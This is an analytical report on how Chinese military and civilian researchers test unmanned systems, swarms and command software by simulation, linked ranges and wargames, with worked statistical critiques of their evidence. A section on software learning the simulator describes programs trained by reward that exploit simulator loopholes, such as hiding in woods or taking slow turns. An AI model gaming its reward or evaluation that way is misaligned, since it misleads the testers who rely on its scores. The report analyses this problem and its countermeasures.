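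This choice makes sense because it uses simulation for conditions that are dangerous or expensive to arrange, such as another ship on a collision course. But the simulated weather has to match the real weather. If the simulated camera shows a storm while the real water is calm, the boat won't pitch and roll as it would in the storm, and obstacle detection will be easier. Liu Hongxiao's team reports that simulation experiments showed the system to be correct and reasonable. This is weaker evidence than a trial at sea would provide, because it depends on how closely the twin matches a real boat.

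### Test sites and the electromagnetic battlefield

Most public information about new test sites concerns civilian ones. The largest is in the Wanshan Islands, off Zhuhai in the South China Sea. Business Insider's *China has started building a 'test field' for unmanned shipping* gave its area as 225 square nautical miles, about 772 square kilometers. Unmanned Systems Technology's *World's Largest Marine Unmanned Systems Test Site Opened* (2018) lists a northern area of 21.6 square kilometers and a southern one of 750, which together match that figure. The China Classification Society, which certifies ships, approved the site for testing perception, obstacle avoidance, remote control and coordination between vessels.

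The unmanned-system island in Suzhou is tiny by comparison. Cang and Guo (2024), in *Unmanned system demonstration island in operation in Suzhou*, report that it opened on 18 October 2024 and covers 0.11 square kilometers of Shengze Lake. A drone flying at 20 m/s would cross a square of that area in about 17 seconds. The city presented the site at a press conference on the "low-altitude economy", the Chinese term for commercial use of drones and air taxis.

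The completed parts of the island include parking for connected cars, docks for automated boats, and landing platforms and test bases for electric aircraft that take off vertically. The north-west still awaits a second phase of construction. *Unmanned System Test Island commences operations in Suzhou, China* (Mansfield, 2024) says that the company behind the project previously used a hangar more than 200 km away. It also says that the lake's clean water and good air make test data more accurate, though tests there cannot show whether equipment works in worse conditions. Neither account mentions simulators or computer-generated participants, so they are evidence of new physical test space but not of an LVC range.

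A supposed large-scale simulator of the electromagnetic battlefield attracted much more attention in 2025. The South China Morning Post's *Mainland China scientists build electronic war game for Taiwan and nearby waters* described an "electromagnetic battlespace emulator" built by Shao Shihai's team at the University of Electronic Science and Technology in Chengdu. The article opened with a scene in which a Chinese jammer southeast of Taiwan gradually covers the island with signals, except for some sheltered valleys.

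The original work, *Accelerated Channel Simulation Algorithm for Large-Scale Battlefield* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), is much more modest. It presents a faster way to calculate how radio signals reflect off terrain and does not mention a location. The researchers divided the ground into flat triangles and calculated how signals pass from one to another. They saved time by reusing the result from the previous moment, when the transmitter was in nearly the same place, and correcting the signal's delay and strength. They then kept only the strongest reflections for each triangle.

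The researchers ran the method in MATLAB on one computer with an ordinary Intel processor. It was about ten times faster than the conventional method, and its average signal delay across 100 random pairs of positions differed from the conventional result by 0.04%. They compared it with other algorithms, not with radio measurements from real terrain, and connected no radar, radio or jammer. They suggest adapting the algorithm for real-time simulation in future work.

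The newspaper also gave the area as 500 square kilometers, but the terrain in the paper measures 500 km by 500 km, or 250,000 square kilometers. The model covers it with only 1,469 triangles, which average about 170 square kilometers each and are roughly 20 km across. Most mountain valleys are narrower than that, so the model can hardly show where a radar could hide. The paper demonstrates, in simulation, one component that a battlefield emulator would need.

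### What Chinese authors take from the United States

Shao's group cites an American program as a motive. The US Department of Defense is funding a digital emulator of the radio battlefield, to which engineers would connect real radars and jammers. According to the South China Morning Post, the emulator was still under development after six years, so Chinese researchers can treat it as a goal but not yet as a proven design.

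Much of the vocabulary of linked testing is also American. Chen Hao's team took up the idea of the logical range and cites a 2008 paper on TENA, the US architecture for connecting test and training ranges. *Summary of Simulation Technology and Its Application in Training Field* (Qiu, Li et al., 2023) analyzes the US Navy's routine training environment, an American air-combat system called Alpha and a large US exercise in 2021, and derives five directions for Chinese research.

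*Research on US Military Test and Evaluation as a Continuum* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examines a reform in which US officials want to keep revising test plans and evaluations throughout a weapon's development, instead of treating each test as a separate hurdle. They intend to do this through digital engineering, in which designers and testers work from shared digital models. The paper connects the reform to artificial intelligence, autonomy and operations that combine several kinds of forces. It also sets out the capabilities the reform requires and draws lessons for the digital transformation of weapons testing.

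The idea suits equipment that developers keep retraining, because staff would expect each change and rerun the relevant simulated and live trials. Shared models would make this cheaper because staff would not need to build a new simulation for each stage.

But if every stage of testing uses the same model, a mistake in the model affects every stage. The maker of the mine-clearing equipment that the 82nd Group Army tested had expected flat ground. If the maker had also supplied the simulation, test staff might have run thousands of successful trials on flat ground before anyone drove the equipment into a trench. The officer found the problem because he chose the ground himself, so a continuous process needs some tests that the equipment's designers don't control. Yang Tao and colleagues are also describing a reform that the US military is still carrying out, so Chinese readers can learn from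 its plans but have few results to judge it by.

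## Test schemes proposed for unmanned vehicles and swarms

Testing a weapon throughout its life requires a plan for when to use a simulation, a linked range or a live trial. A group of Chinese army researchers has proposed such a plan for unmanned vehicles, developed from an earlier scheme for training tank units.

### From parallel training to the parallel battlefield

In *Study on The Theory and Technology of Parallel Training*, a 2017 conference paper from the Academy of Army Armored Force in Beijing, Dong, Guo and Wang complain that umpires keep interrupting exercises and judge the results subjectively. They propose a system with "one space, two networks and three parallel layers". The space is a virtual copy of the training ground in which every participant appears. One network carries the umpires' data and the other carries the units' own messages. The layers are real equipment, simulators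 and computer-generated forces.

Crews who aim directly at a target, such as tank crews, train on real ground, while crews who fire at targets they can't see mostly train in simulators. If a simulated howitzer fires at a real tank, the virtual battlefield calculates the damage and sends the result to the tank.

Dong and his co-authors credit Wang's ACP approach and the American TENA architecture, but their scheme is a live-virtual-constructive exercise described in ACP terms. They count the real equipment and the simulators as the "artificial systems", whereas in Wang's theory an artificial system runs beside the real equipment. They also include no step for correcting a model when a real tank behaves differently from it.

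The most detailed passage covers lost connections. If a tank's data arrives late, the software fits a curve to its recent positions and estimates the next one. After a set number of missed updates, a computer-generated tank replaces it. The crew can ask to rejoin at a designated place, but if they can't repair the fault, the computer controls their tank until the end.

Switching in a substitute vehicle makes sense in training because the other crews still have an opponent, but in a test it could hide the most useful result. The 82nd Group Army learned something important when its mine-clearing equipment had trouble communicating, and a substitute would have hidden the problem. Test staff could still use the method if they recorded each switch and didn't credit the equipment with anything its substitute did. The paper presents a concept and reports no measurements.

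Dong and Guo also co-wrote *Dynamic Testing Architecture of Intelligent Unmanned Systems Based on Parallel Battlefields* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2025), which applies the idea to testing unmanned systems throughout their lives. Its parallel battlefield has physical, virtual and cognitive parts. The first two resemble the training ground and its copy. In Chinese military writing, "cognitive" usually refers to what people perceive, believe and decide, and for an unmanned vehicle it would presumably include how the software interprets the situation. If a robot scout drives around a wood instead of through it, its track shows the detour, but testers need the software's record to tell whether it detected an ambush or mistook a bush for a soldier.

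The scheme is a loop in which engineers map the physical battlefield closely onto a virtual one, where a red force (the home side, in Chinese usage) fights a blue force. They use the results to improve their models, transfer what the system has learned to real vehicles, and assess how those vehicles perform. Each battlefield is supposed to "drive" the other, which adds the correction step that parallel training lacked. People work alongside the machines, and a central cloud shares control with the equipment in the field.

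The value of the red-blue stage depends on the quality of the simulated enemy. For example, if the blue force lays ambushes only at the edges of woods, the red vehicle may learn to stay 300 m from any trees, and its survival rate might rise from 50% to 90%. A blue force that hides in drainage ditches could push the rate back down to 50%. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *Method for Testing and Evaluating Intelligence Level of Virtual Forces*, and write that a system for testing simulated forces is still lacking. They propose scoring such forces on task completion and on how effective, adaptable and efficient their "cognition" is, then placing them on a nine-level scale. They apply the method in one case study. A high level would show that the simulated enemy is clever, but it may still fight differently from the real one.

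The final assessment includes a confidence analysis, which must account for differences in the quality of the evidence. Suppose a vehicle completes its route in 950 of 1,000 simulated runs and 14 of 20 real ones. The simulation is evidently too easy, because if the real success rate were 95%, the chance of 14 or fewer successes in 20 runs would be about 3 in 10,000. Pooling the results would give a misleading success rate of 94.5%, with a margin of error under 2 points. The real runs alone give a range of 46% to 88%.

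Liu Dayong and colleagues write in their abstract that the architecture "effectively met" the need to evaluate and upgrade unmanned systems in repeated cycles. They also report a feasibility analysis and say they "demonstrated" the key technologies, but the abstract mentions no vehicle, test range or measurement for either, and "demonstrated" could mean that they argued the case on paper. They end with recommendations for putting the architecture into practice, so it is best classed as a concept.

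Other military institutes have similar plans. In *Research on Construction Method of Digital-Intelligent Parallel Battlefield for Air Defense*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) call for a single parallel battlefield to serve research, combat, testing and training. Du, Deng and colleagues (2025), from the Academy of Military Sciences, argue in *Design of Intelligent System Test Environment Architecture Based on Data Evolution* that traditional architectures can't handle the variety of resources and data involved in testing intelligent systems.

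### Why swarm trials neither repeat nor generalize

In *Research on Theoretical Framework of Simulative Experiment Evalution for Intelligent Unmanned Swarm*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) propose four test models: technology, equipment, swarm, and system of systems (different kinds of equipment operating together). For patrol drones, a technology test might check an image recognizer on recorded pictures, and an equipment test might send one drone along a route. A swarm test would have all the drones search an area together, and a system-of-systems test would have the swarm work with a command post and artillery against an opponent.

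This framework is also only a concept, but dividing the tests into levels is useful because a fault in the recognizer is much cheaper to find on recorded pictures than in a mass flight. The lower levels can't replace the higher ones, though. One drone can't surround a target, so tests on single drones can't show whether a swarm can. Wang Jipeng's team call such abilities emergent and add that swarm trials can be neither repeated nor generalized.

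Repeating a flight can give a different result because a gust or a late message can change which drone takes which target. Suppose a mission involves 20 independent decisions like this, and each comes out the same way in 95% of repeats. All 20 then come out the same only 36% of the time ($0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$). Staff may therefore never be able to recreate a flight in which something odd happened, but they can recreate a simulated one if they saved the random numbers.

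Tests of a small swarm do not reliably predict how a larger one will behave. Suppose every drone sends 20 messages a second on a shared radio channel, and each message occupies the channel for a millisecond. Ten drones use 20% of the channel, and 50 use all of it. With more than 50, messages wait in a queue and the drones steer by old positions. A hundred successful flights with ten drones would not reveal this problem. Results against one opponent may also not hold against another, especially one that has watched the earlier trials.

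### What swarm tests have measured

Chinese organizations have run some large swarm trials. *Review on current status and technology method of unmanned swarm test evaluation* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2024) lists a 2018 flight of 20 drones that cooperated autonomously. In another 2018 demonstration, 56 unmanned boats practised keeping formation, reallocating tasks and coping with faults.

Zhao Ruirui's team collected measures from the literature that include the share of an area a swarm searches, the time it takes to assemble, lost data packets and the proportion of drones that survive. They judge the indicators unclear, the standards vague and the methods outdated. None of the measures in their table counts actions outside the mission, so a swarm that searched its whole area could get full marks for coverage even if two spare drones were circling a nearby village.

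Liang, Hou and colleagues at the Air Force Engineering University found in *Review on Evaluation and Theoretical Methods of Unmanned Swarm Test* (2020) that Chinese work had no theory of swarm testing, no standards, no general-purpose test environment and no method for judging autonomous cooperation in combat. Researchers could check individual performance figures, but work on testing cooperative combat was, in their words, basically blank.

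Liang and his colleagues want to test a swarm's network, algorithms and capabilities separately. For the algorithms, they want to know when the software works, when it doesn't and which inputs defeat it. Their worked example is about the network, and asks how well a swarm stays connected when an enemy shoots drones down. They give each drone a share $S_i$ of the total influence, based on how many neighbors it has and how much the network's efficiency drops without it. The score for the whole network is

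$$D = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i \ln S_i.$$

The score is highest when all drones have equal influence, and for 100 drones the maximum is $\ln 100 \approx 4.61$. Liang's team simulated two random networks of 100 drones, which scored 4.41 and 4.49. The higher-scoring network kept more drones connected, whether the simulated attacker chose targets at random or picked the most important drones.

Two networks are a small sample, and the formula measures how evenly influence is spread rather than resilience. If 100 drones form a ring in which each communicates only with its two neighbors, all have equal influence and the ring gets the maximum score. Yet an attacker can split the ring by destroying any two drones that aren't neighbors. A network in which every drone communicates with every other gets the same score but is far harder to break.

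Simulation could supply part of the missing test environment. *Research status and trend of key technologies for simulation test* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2022), from the company Hunan Vanguard Group, reviews how to build a simulated environment for swarms, from its architecture and models to the evaluation of results. In *Intelligent Assessment Method for MAV/UAV Collaborative Combat Effectiveness* (2025), Zhao, Chen and colleagues simulated attacks by crewed and uncrewed aircraft on surface targets, then trained a neural network on the results to estimate how effective a plan would be. The network may be fast enough to help commanders decide, but it will also reproduce the simulation's mistakes.

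The choice of measures is also a problem in live trials. Cui, Sun and colleagues (2025) write in *基于UAF的装备作战试验指标体系构建方法* that badly chosen measures have turned some operational tests into little more than performance tests in extreme environments. They instead divide the mission into small "meta-tasks" and derive the measures from those, using drone reconnaissance as their example.

### The 2025 standard for verification testing

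On 29 September 2025, the Chinese Institute of Command and Control (CICC), a learned society, addressed the lack of standards by publishing several parts of its series *Collaborative awareness, decision-making, and control for unmanned systems*. T/CICC 02008-2025 is the part on verification testing.

The "T" marks a group standard, which an association writes and anyone may choose to adopt. The 16 organizations that drafted it include universities, the Chinese Flight Test Establishment, the drone maker Ziyan and an agricultural development company, but no PLA unit. Anhui University also took part, and one individual drafter is a Wang Xiao, probably the Xiao Wang who worked on parallel testing for cars. The standard cites civilian drone standards for temperature, vibration and electromagnetic compatibility, although its tests include judging an enemy's intentions. It doesn't bind the PLA,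 and its publication doesn't show that anyone has used it on a test range.

CICC sets out three stages:

| Stage | What is real | What testers mainly check |
|---|---|---|
| Digital simulation | The software under test | Whether algorithms, communication rules and plans work in complex and extreme cases |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | Some computers, radios and sensor processors | Whether the hardware keeps up and copes with delays and lost data |
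| Physical test | The whole swarm, on a site of at least 2 km by 2 km | Mission success, speed of response and use of resources amid difficult terrain and jamming |

At each stage the testers set up and check the equipment, run the scenarios, collect and analyze the data, and write a report. A review decides whether the swarm goes on to the next stage. Simulation comes first, so it is a cheap way to screen swarms before the later stages. The final report has to compare results across the stages, which would show where the simulation was wrong, but the CICC procedure includes no step for correcting it. A test team could turn the procedure into a parallel experiment by adding that step.

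The strictest numerical limits apply to the instruments. Testers may lose at most 1% of the data, and the vehicles' clocks must agree within 10 milliseconds. There is no minimum detection rate, maximum number of collisions or required number of repeat runs for the swarm, so the reviewers have to decide what counts as a pass.

The formulas are in a companion part, T/CICC 02007-2025, CICC's *Effectiveness evaluation* (2025). Its drafters give as examples a minimum score of 0.8 for assessing threats and issuing warnings, and a maximum delay of 200 milliseconds. They combine all the measures into one score between 0 and 1. A system has "simple intelligence" below 0.35, "group cooperation" from 0.35 to 0.75, and "swarm intelligence" above 0.75.

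A single score can hide a dangerous weakness. If ten measures have equal weight, a swarm that scores 0.85 on nine of them and zero on avoiding collisions gets 0.765, which is in the top grade. The actual weights depend partly on experts' rankings and partly on how much the compared swarms differ on each measure. If every swarm avoids exactly half of its conflicts, the differences between swarms give conflict avoidance no weight, so its weight comes only from the experts' ranking.

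Testers have to cover at least three combinations of weather and light: a clear day, rain at dusk, and fog at night. This minimum covers only three of the nine possible combinations and leaves out, for example, a wet road in full sun. Testers who run only these three also can't tell whether a swarm that fails in fog at night failed because of the fog or the darkness. The drafting is careless in places as well. For example, the table for recording results defines the number of correctly identified targets as the total number of targets present.

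### A patrol swarm in the three stages

Suppose six drones and two boats guard a reservoir, each watching one of eight sectors. If the others receive no signal from a vehicle for five seconds, they treat it as lost and divide its sector among themselves.

In the digital simulation, the swarm finds 94 of 100 intruding boats. When the testers delay messages by up to two seconds, block satellite navigation and remove one drone, the remaining vehicles produce a new plan in 0.6 seconds. The reviewers accept the 94% detection rate. In the second stage, the testers connect the real onboard computers and radios to the simulation. Planning now takes 1.5 seconds because these computers are slower, so the developers simplify the code. At the reservoir, the testers cover a drone's satellite antenna, jam some radio frequencies and order another drone to leave the network. The others reconnect, and the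 swarm passes after the testers record how long that took and how many links remain.

Some weeks later, a hill blocks the radio between two halves of the swarm for eight seconds. The software in each half treats the other four vehicles as lost and spreads its own four over all eight sectors. Vehicles from the two halves now cross the same sectors with no information about each other, and two drones nearly collide. The software has worked as written, but its designers had planned for vehicles failing and had not considered that a swarm could split into two working halves. CICC's list of extreme conditions includes delays and failed vehicles but not this kind of split.

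Even if the split had happened during the trial, the scores might not have shown it. CICC defines the conflict avoidance rate as conflicts avoided divided by conflicts identified in the plans. If one half identifies ten conflicts among its own vehicles, the other identifies eight, and they resolve them all, the rate is 18 out of 18. The near miss isn't counted because neither half knew about it. Behavior consistency, the share of actions that match the expected strategy, would also be perfect, since every vehicle followed the rule for lost neighbors.

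Physical tests would still record the near miss, because the reference system has to track every vehicle and the distances between them. A tester could find it by looking up the smallest distance between any two vehicles. In simulation, testers could also cut random sets of radio links thousands of times and raise an alarm whenever two vehicles came within 10 m of each other. The alarm would work even if nobody had thought of the hill, but it would not go off if both halves chased the same fishing boat and left the rest of the shore unwatched.

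## Computational experiments for evaluating command systems

A command system is the people, software and communications through which a commander directs forces. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) separates command, which means setting the intent and the starting conditions, from control, which means changing those conditions as events unfold. Test staff can time the software and count its crashes, but no instrument can measure whether a commander was right to send the reserve north. To judge the system's decisions, they need to see the results in a battle, preferably one they can repeat.

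Command systems are also hard to model because they consist mostly of software and work closely with people, according to Chen Zhixin, Lu and colleagues (2025) in *指挥控制系统数字孪生研究*. They propose stages through which a digital twin of a command system could mature and count human initiative among the unsolved problems, but their paper is conceptual. Other Chinese groups put the command system, or a model of it, into a simulated battle with simulated units and commanders. In Wang's ACP approach, such a simulation is an artificial society.

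### Building an artificial combat society

An artificial combat society is made up of agents, small programs that each represent a soldier, a vehicle or a commander. Each agent has a state, which includes its position, ammunition and damage. It receives information only from its own sensors and incoming messages, and it chooses actions by rules. A tank's rule might be to fire at the nearest enemy within 2 km, and a commander's might be to send the reserve to any platoon that reports an attack. The terrain model determines how fast agents move and what they can see, and the communications model determines which messages arrive and how late.

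Suppose a platoon can hold a bridge for 20 minutes. Its report takes 2 minutes to reach the battalion, the simulated staff take 8 minutes to decide, and the reserve takes 14 minutes to drive there. The reserve arrives after 24 minutes, and the bridge is lost. Testers then replace the simulated staff with the command software under evaluation, which decides in 1 minute. The reserve arrives after 17 minutes, in time to save the bridge. Since the testers changed nothing else, they can attribute the better result to the software, at least in this model.

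CICC, which published the swarm-testing standard, also describes a system for running such battles in its *Requirements for the design of an intelligent wargame system* (2025). The Institute of Automation led the drafting. At each step, the wargame engine sends each side its own view of the battlefield, so that neither side sees what the other has hidden. It collects both sides' commands, checks which ones the rules allow, works out the results and produces the next situation. Players can be people or programs, including large language models. The system describes the situation to a language model in text and converts its reply into moves.

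### Designing and scoring the runs

Testers vary conditions such as the size of the attack or the share of radio messages that get through, and run each setting repeatedly. CICC's engine lets them fix the starting point, or seed, of the random numbers that decide hits and misses. Two command programs can then start the same battle with the same random numbers, although the battles diverge once the programs give different orders.

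CICC lists points for capturing control points, for surviving units and for combat, along with the margin of victory and a total, but it doesn't fix the weights. Suppose the control point is a bridge worth 50 points and each surviving vehicle is worth 5. A program that holds the bridge with 4 of its 10 vehicles left gets 70 points, and a program that gives up the bridge and keeps 9 vehicles gets 45. If each vehicle is worth 10 points, both programs get 90, and if it is worth more than 10, the program that gave up the bridge wins. Testers who set the weights after seeing the results can therefore decide which program wins.

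A total score also doesn't show who made the decisions. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* points out that software that looks for information on its own gains decision rights, because its choice of sources determines what the commander has to reason with. If the software never requests images from the drone in the south, the commander will probably send the reserve north and believe the choice was free. The paper also criticizes the usual models of command as a loop, such as observe, orient, decide and act, because they follow a single decision-maker and leave out the limits of authority and the exchanges between levels of command. CICC builds its wargame agents around that loop, so testers would have to check those limits and exchanges separately.

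### A missile defense made of agents

*A framework for equipment systems-of-systems effectiveness evaluation using parallel experiments approach* (Cheng, Fan and Zhang, 2015) is the clearest early example of this kind of evaluation. It deals with the effectiveness of a system of systems, in this case a missile defense. Cheng and Zhang worked at the National University of Defense Technology and Fan at the Academy of Equipment.

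The researchers built an artificial missile-defense system out of agents and ran three sets of computational experiments on it: one that varied a single factor, one that varied several factors, and one that moved the defense positions. They analyzed the results statistically and found that the altitude of the "secondary interception missile" was not a key factor in effectiveness, while moving the defense position forward increased effectiveness.

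The second finding makes physical sense. A battery 60 km farther forward can engage a warhead travelling at 2 km/s about 30 seconds earlier. If the crew needs 25 seconds to check the first shot and fire again, it gains a second shot. With a 70% chance of a hit each time, the share of warheads that get through falls from 30% to 9%. But a forward battery is also easier to attack. If the simulated enemy never fires at the battery, the experiment will favor moving it forward, whatever a real enemy would do.

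The finding about altitude probably also depends on the attack. If a first layer of interceptors stops 95 of 100 warheads, no change to a second layer can stop more than the remaining 5. A larger salvo that uses up the first layer's interceptors could make the second layer's altitude matter a great deal.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that the case shows their method is feasible, which is a fair claim for a simulation demonstration. Despite the phrase "parallel experiments" in the title, all the reported experiments take place in the artificial system, with no real firing alongside to correct it. Other researchers would also struggle to check the work, because the CoMSES catalog of computational models lists a narrative, flow charts and a mathematical description for the model, but no code.

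### Measuring the simulated forces

Liu Dayong's group call the four indicators they propose for scoring simulated forces the "4M" system. For simulated troops who defend a bridge, the indicators might work like this:

| Indicator | What testers might measure |
|---|---|
| Task completion effectiveness | Whether the troops still hold the bridge at the end |
| Cognitive effectiveness | Whether they recognize which of two attacks is the real one |
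| Cognitive adaptability | Whether they respond when the attacker changes route |
| Cognitive efficiency | How quickly, and from how many reports, they work this out |

The testers collect the data by putting the forces into a changing fight that provokes intelligent behavior. Separating the indicators is useful because troops can hold a bridge through luck or superior numbers even if they misread the whole attack. Liu and colleagues also compare three ways of running the evaluation. Their case study is meant to show how to apply the method, and they name no simulator and give no scores in the abstract.

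If the real enemy's staff take half an hour to react, the best stand-in is a simulated force that also takes half an hour, even though it would rank low on the group's nine-level scale. Testers would have to know how the enemy fights to choose the right level, and the 4M indicators don't provide that information.

### Command software with its own simulation

Some Chinese authors want a simulation to run beside the command system during operations as well. *Knowledge Engineering in Simulation of Parallel Military System* (Qiu and Zhang, 2015) covers the design of a parallel battlefield. *Parallel Simulation System for Aircraft Formation* (Chen Miao, Sun and Liu, 2016) covers command of a group of aircraft. It starts from the components of one aircraft, then describes the structure and workflow of the parallel simulation, and models the formation at several levels of detail.

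Wang himself co-wrote a more recent design, *Parallel unmanned command and control system based on PREA loop* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), which organizes the command of unmanned forces around planning, readiness, execution and assessment. One part of the system describes the physical battlefield and assesses results, another makes plans and tests them in simulation, a third turns the chosen plan into orders, and the last monitors the units carrying them out. All three papers offer concepts or designs, and none reports a measured gain over ordinary command.

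A command system that chooses plans by simulating them would be hard to evaluate by computational experiment. If testers judge its plan in the same simulation, the plan will nearly always look good, because the system chose it for doing best there. An error in the terrain data would affect both the choice of plan and its evaluation, so the testers would miss it. They need a separately built simulation or a field test with real units.

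### Judging decision software by wargame

In *From Chess to Warfighting*, a paper from Taiwan's Institute for National Defense and Security Research, Hsieh Pei-Shiue (2021) explains that much of this work is based on the reasoning that researchers must show AI can gain the upper hand in computer wargames before it can help with military decisions. *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Digital Wargaming in Support of Decision-Making* (2024) describes two Chinese systems. AlphaWar was inspired by AlphaStar, the Google DeepMind program that beat top players of the video game StarCraft II. Mozi covers joint operations from the campaign level to the tactical level, keeps people involved, and lets developers create and train agents.

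A program's success at ordinary games is a weak guide to how well it will do in wargames. Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Intelligent Decision Making Technology and Challenge of Wargame*, point out that wargames have unequal sides, more realistic randomness and a high risk in each decision. Because the sides are unequal, a win rate means little without a baseline. A program that wins 60% of its battles is doing worse than experienced officers if they win 70% with the same forces from the same position.

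Two of that review's five authors also helped draft CICC's *Technical requirements for algorithms and models of intelligent wargaming systems* (2025), which includes the most detailed public test procedure. Testers generate more than 100 standard cases for each intensity of fighting, in settings such as street combat, air defense or a supply shortage. They begin with normal conditions, then add hidden enemies and lost messages, and finally combine jamming with cut supply lines until the software fails. Next, the software plays alongside people, and military experts score its key decisions. In the last stage, testers compare it with a rule-based program, an older learning program and human experts.

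CICC also wants evidence that training is stable, including the results of ten separate training runs and the drop in performance when 20% of the training labels are wrong. For tactics, it suggests having experts give scores from 0 to 10 and counting rule violations, such as breaches of the law of war. It asks for a preset win rate and enough repeats for statistical significance, but gives no figure for either.

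The contributors include a PLA information engineering university and a test and training base of the National University of Defense Technology, but the stated scope is defense education, emergency response and business games. Like CICC's swarm standard, it doesn't bind the PLA.

Published scores are scarce, and those in *WGSR-Bench* (2025) measure how well players understand a wargame position rather than how often they win. People recruited from military academies and gaming communities scored 79.9 points. The best model, Doubao-v1, scored 58.2, while GLM-4V and Qwen-VL-Plus scored about 27 each. These models are well over a year old, so the gap may have closed. The test remains useful because it can show when a program lost a battle by misreading the map, which a win rate can't.

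### What a 60% win rate covers

Suppose a command program wins 120 of 200 simulated battles, or 60%. The standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{200}} \approx 0.035,$$

and the usual 95% interval extends 1.96 times that far on each side, about 7 points. The program's win rate in this simulation is therefore probably between 53% and 67%. The interval allows for lucky and unlucky random numbers, and it assumes that the 200 runs are independent.

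That assumption can fail badly. For example, the testers may have run ten scenarios 20 times each, and the program may have won every run of six scenarios and lost every run of the other four. They would then have ten independent results instead of 200, and the 95% interval for the program's win rate in new scenarios of the same kind would be about 26% to 88%. CICC's 100 different cases would help far more than extra repeats of the same ten.

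A wrong rule in the simulation does more damage, because repeating the runs can't reveal it. For example, the simulation might let smoke block every anti-tank missile when the real enemy has missiles that can track targets through it. If 40 of the program's 120 wins in 200 runs depended on advancing behind smoke and would have been losses in reality, its true win rate would be 40%, not 60%. Increasing the number of runs to 2,000 would narrow the confidence interval to about 2 points on either side of 60%, making the testers more confident in the wrong number.

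Opponent validity, or how well the simulated enemy represents the one the software will face, matters just as much. Suppose the software wins 75% of battles against enemies who attack head-on and 30% against enemies who feint first. If two-thirds of the simulated enemies attack head-on, it wins 60% of its simulated battles. It would win 45% against a real enemy who feints two-thirds of the time.

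Rankings can mislead in the same way. Elo ratings, used in chess, place all players on a single scale, which cannot represent cases where program A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. Testers who use only B as the opponent will conclude that A is strong. Testing against several different opponents, as in CICC's final stage, makes this mistake less likely.

A real enemy will also look for the program's weaknesses. Chang's *A Study of the Transformation in PLA Wargaming*, published in a Taiwanese navy journal, names two PLA decision systems, Zhanlu and Xianzhi, and recommends that Taiwan defeat such software with corrupted data and tactical deception. CICC wants its wargames to include deception. But a simulated opponent can use only the tricks that its developers gave it or that it discovers within the rules, and these may not include corrupting the program's data from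 outside the game.

### Different models that fit the same data

Testers can check an artificial combat society against records of past exercises, but a good fit is weaker evidence than it looks because different models can fit the same records. In the bridge example, suppose the records show only that 10 minutes passed between the platoon's report and the order to the reserve. The first model attributes 2 minutes to radio delay and 8 to the staff's decision. A second model with 8 minutes of radio delay and 2 of decision time fits the records equally well. The reserve arrives after 24 minutes in both models.

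When the software cuts the decision to 1 minute, the reserve arrives after 17 minutes in the first model and saves the bridge, but in the second it arrives after 23 minutes and the bridge is lost. More records of the same total time could never show which model is right, but a few separate measurements of the radio delay would. A large simulated combat society has hundreds of adjustable numbers like these, so a model that matches past battles well can still be wrong about a new command system.

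### Software that learns the simulator

Software trained in the same simulator used to evaluate it can learn the simulator's errors. Training rewards whatever wins, and a program that plays millions of battles will probably find a flaw that human players miss. For instance, if simulated vehicles in a wood stay invisible until an enemy is next to them, the program may learn to cross the map from wood to wood. In reality, a drone with a thermal camera would find the vehicles quickly.

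CICC warns developers about programs that exploit loopholes in the reward, and recommends penalties for illegal moves, stalling and firing on friendly units. It also advises training on varied scenarios so that a program doesn't fit just one. These precautions are sensible, but a penalty for illegal moves wouldn't prevent moving from wood to wood, which is legal, and penalties work only against tricks that the developers have recognized.

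CICC's own high-speed training procedure has a flaw of this kind, because the engine collects each program's moves in turn and advances the battle only when it has them all. A program that takes 40 seconds to choose its moves is therefore not penalized, although a real enemy moving at 10 m/s would have advanced 400 m in that time. Developers who pick versions by win rate alone will tend to keep slow, thorough ones. CICC asks testers to measure response time separately, which should catch this particular flaw.

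To find flaws that nobody has listed, testers can freeze the program and run it in a simulator that another team built. If its win rate falls, say from 60% to 35%, they should examine the moves that stopped working. A similar win rate in both simulators is reassuring only where the two teams made different assumptions, but both may, for example, have copied the same table of missile ranges.

### Comparing options

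Defenders of these experiments can reply that commanders and designers mostly need to choose between options, which requires less accuracy than predicting outcomes. For example, a simulation that makes every weapon too accurate might give plan A a 60% chance of success and plan B 50%, when the true figures are 45% and 35%. A is still the better choice, even though both estimates are wrong. But the staff need enough runs to distinguish the plans. With 200 independent runs of each, the margin of error on the 10-point difference is almost 10 points, though using the same random numbers for both plans can narrow it.

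This argument works when the error affects both options about equally. It doesn't help with approval, which usually depends on whether a system reaches a required level. It also fails when the error favors one option, a particular risk when comparing software with human staff. A simulation that delivers every report complete and on time may help the software much more than it helps officers who are used to gaps and contradictions.

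Testers can look for such errors by varying the doubtful assumption. Suppose plan A needs constant radio contact, and its 60% falls by 4 points for every 10% of messages that the enemy blocks. Plan B relies on orders given in advance and stays at 50%. Plan A is then better only if the enemy blocks less than a quarter of the messages. Instead of predicting the battle, the staff have to judge whether the enemy can block more than that, which they can investigate with real radios and jammers on a range.

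## Measuring how far a simulation can be trusted

Staff who use a simulation to approve a missile, rather than to choose between two plans, need to know how large its errors are. Engineers divide this assessment into several checks with confusingly similar names.

### Verification, validation and accreditation

Verification means checking that a simulation program does what its designers intended. For example, a program might predict where an anti-tank missile will strike in a crosswind. If the wind table is in kilometers per hour and the code reads it as meters per second, the simulated wind is 3.6 times too strong. An engineer can find that mistake by comparing the code with the design documents, without firing a missile.

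Validation means checking the simulation against the real world. Code with no mistakes can still give wrong answers, for instance if the designers assumed a steady wind and the missile flies across a gusty valley. Detecting such an error takes live firings while measuring the wind.

Accreditation is an official decision to accept the program for a particular use. A test center might accept it for estimating hits by day, at ranges of 2 to 4 km, in winds of up to 8 m/s. The decision should rest on the other two checks, but an official can accredit a poor program, so accreditation adds no evidence beyond those checks.

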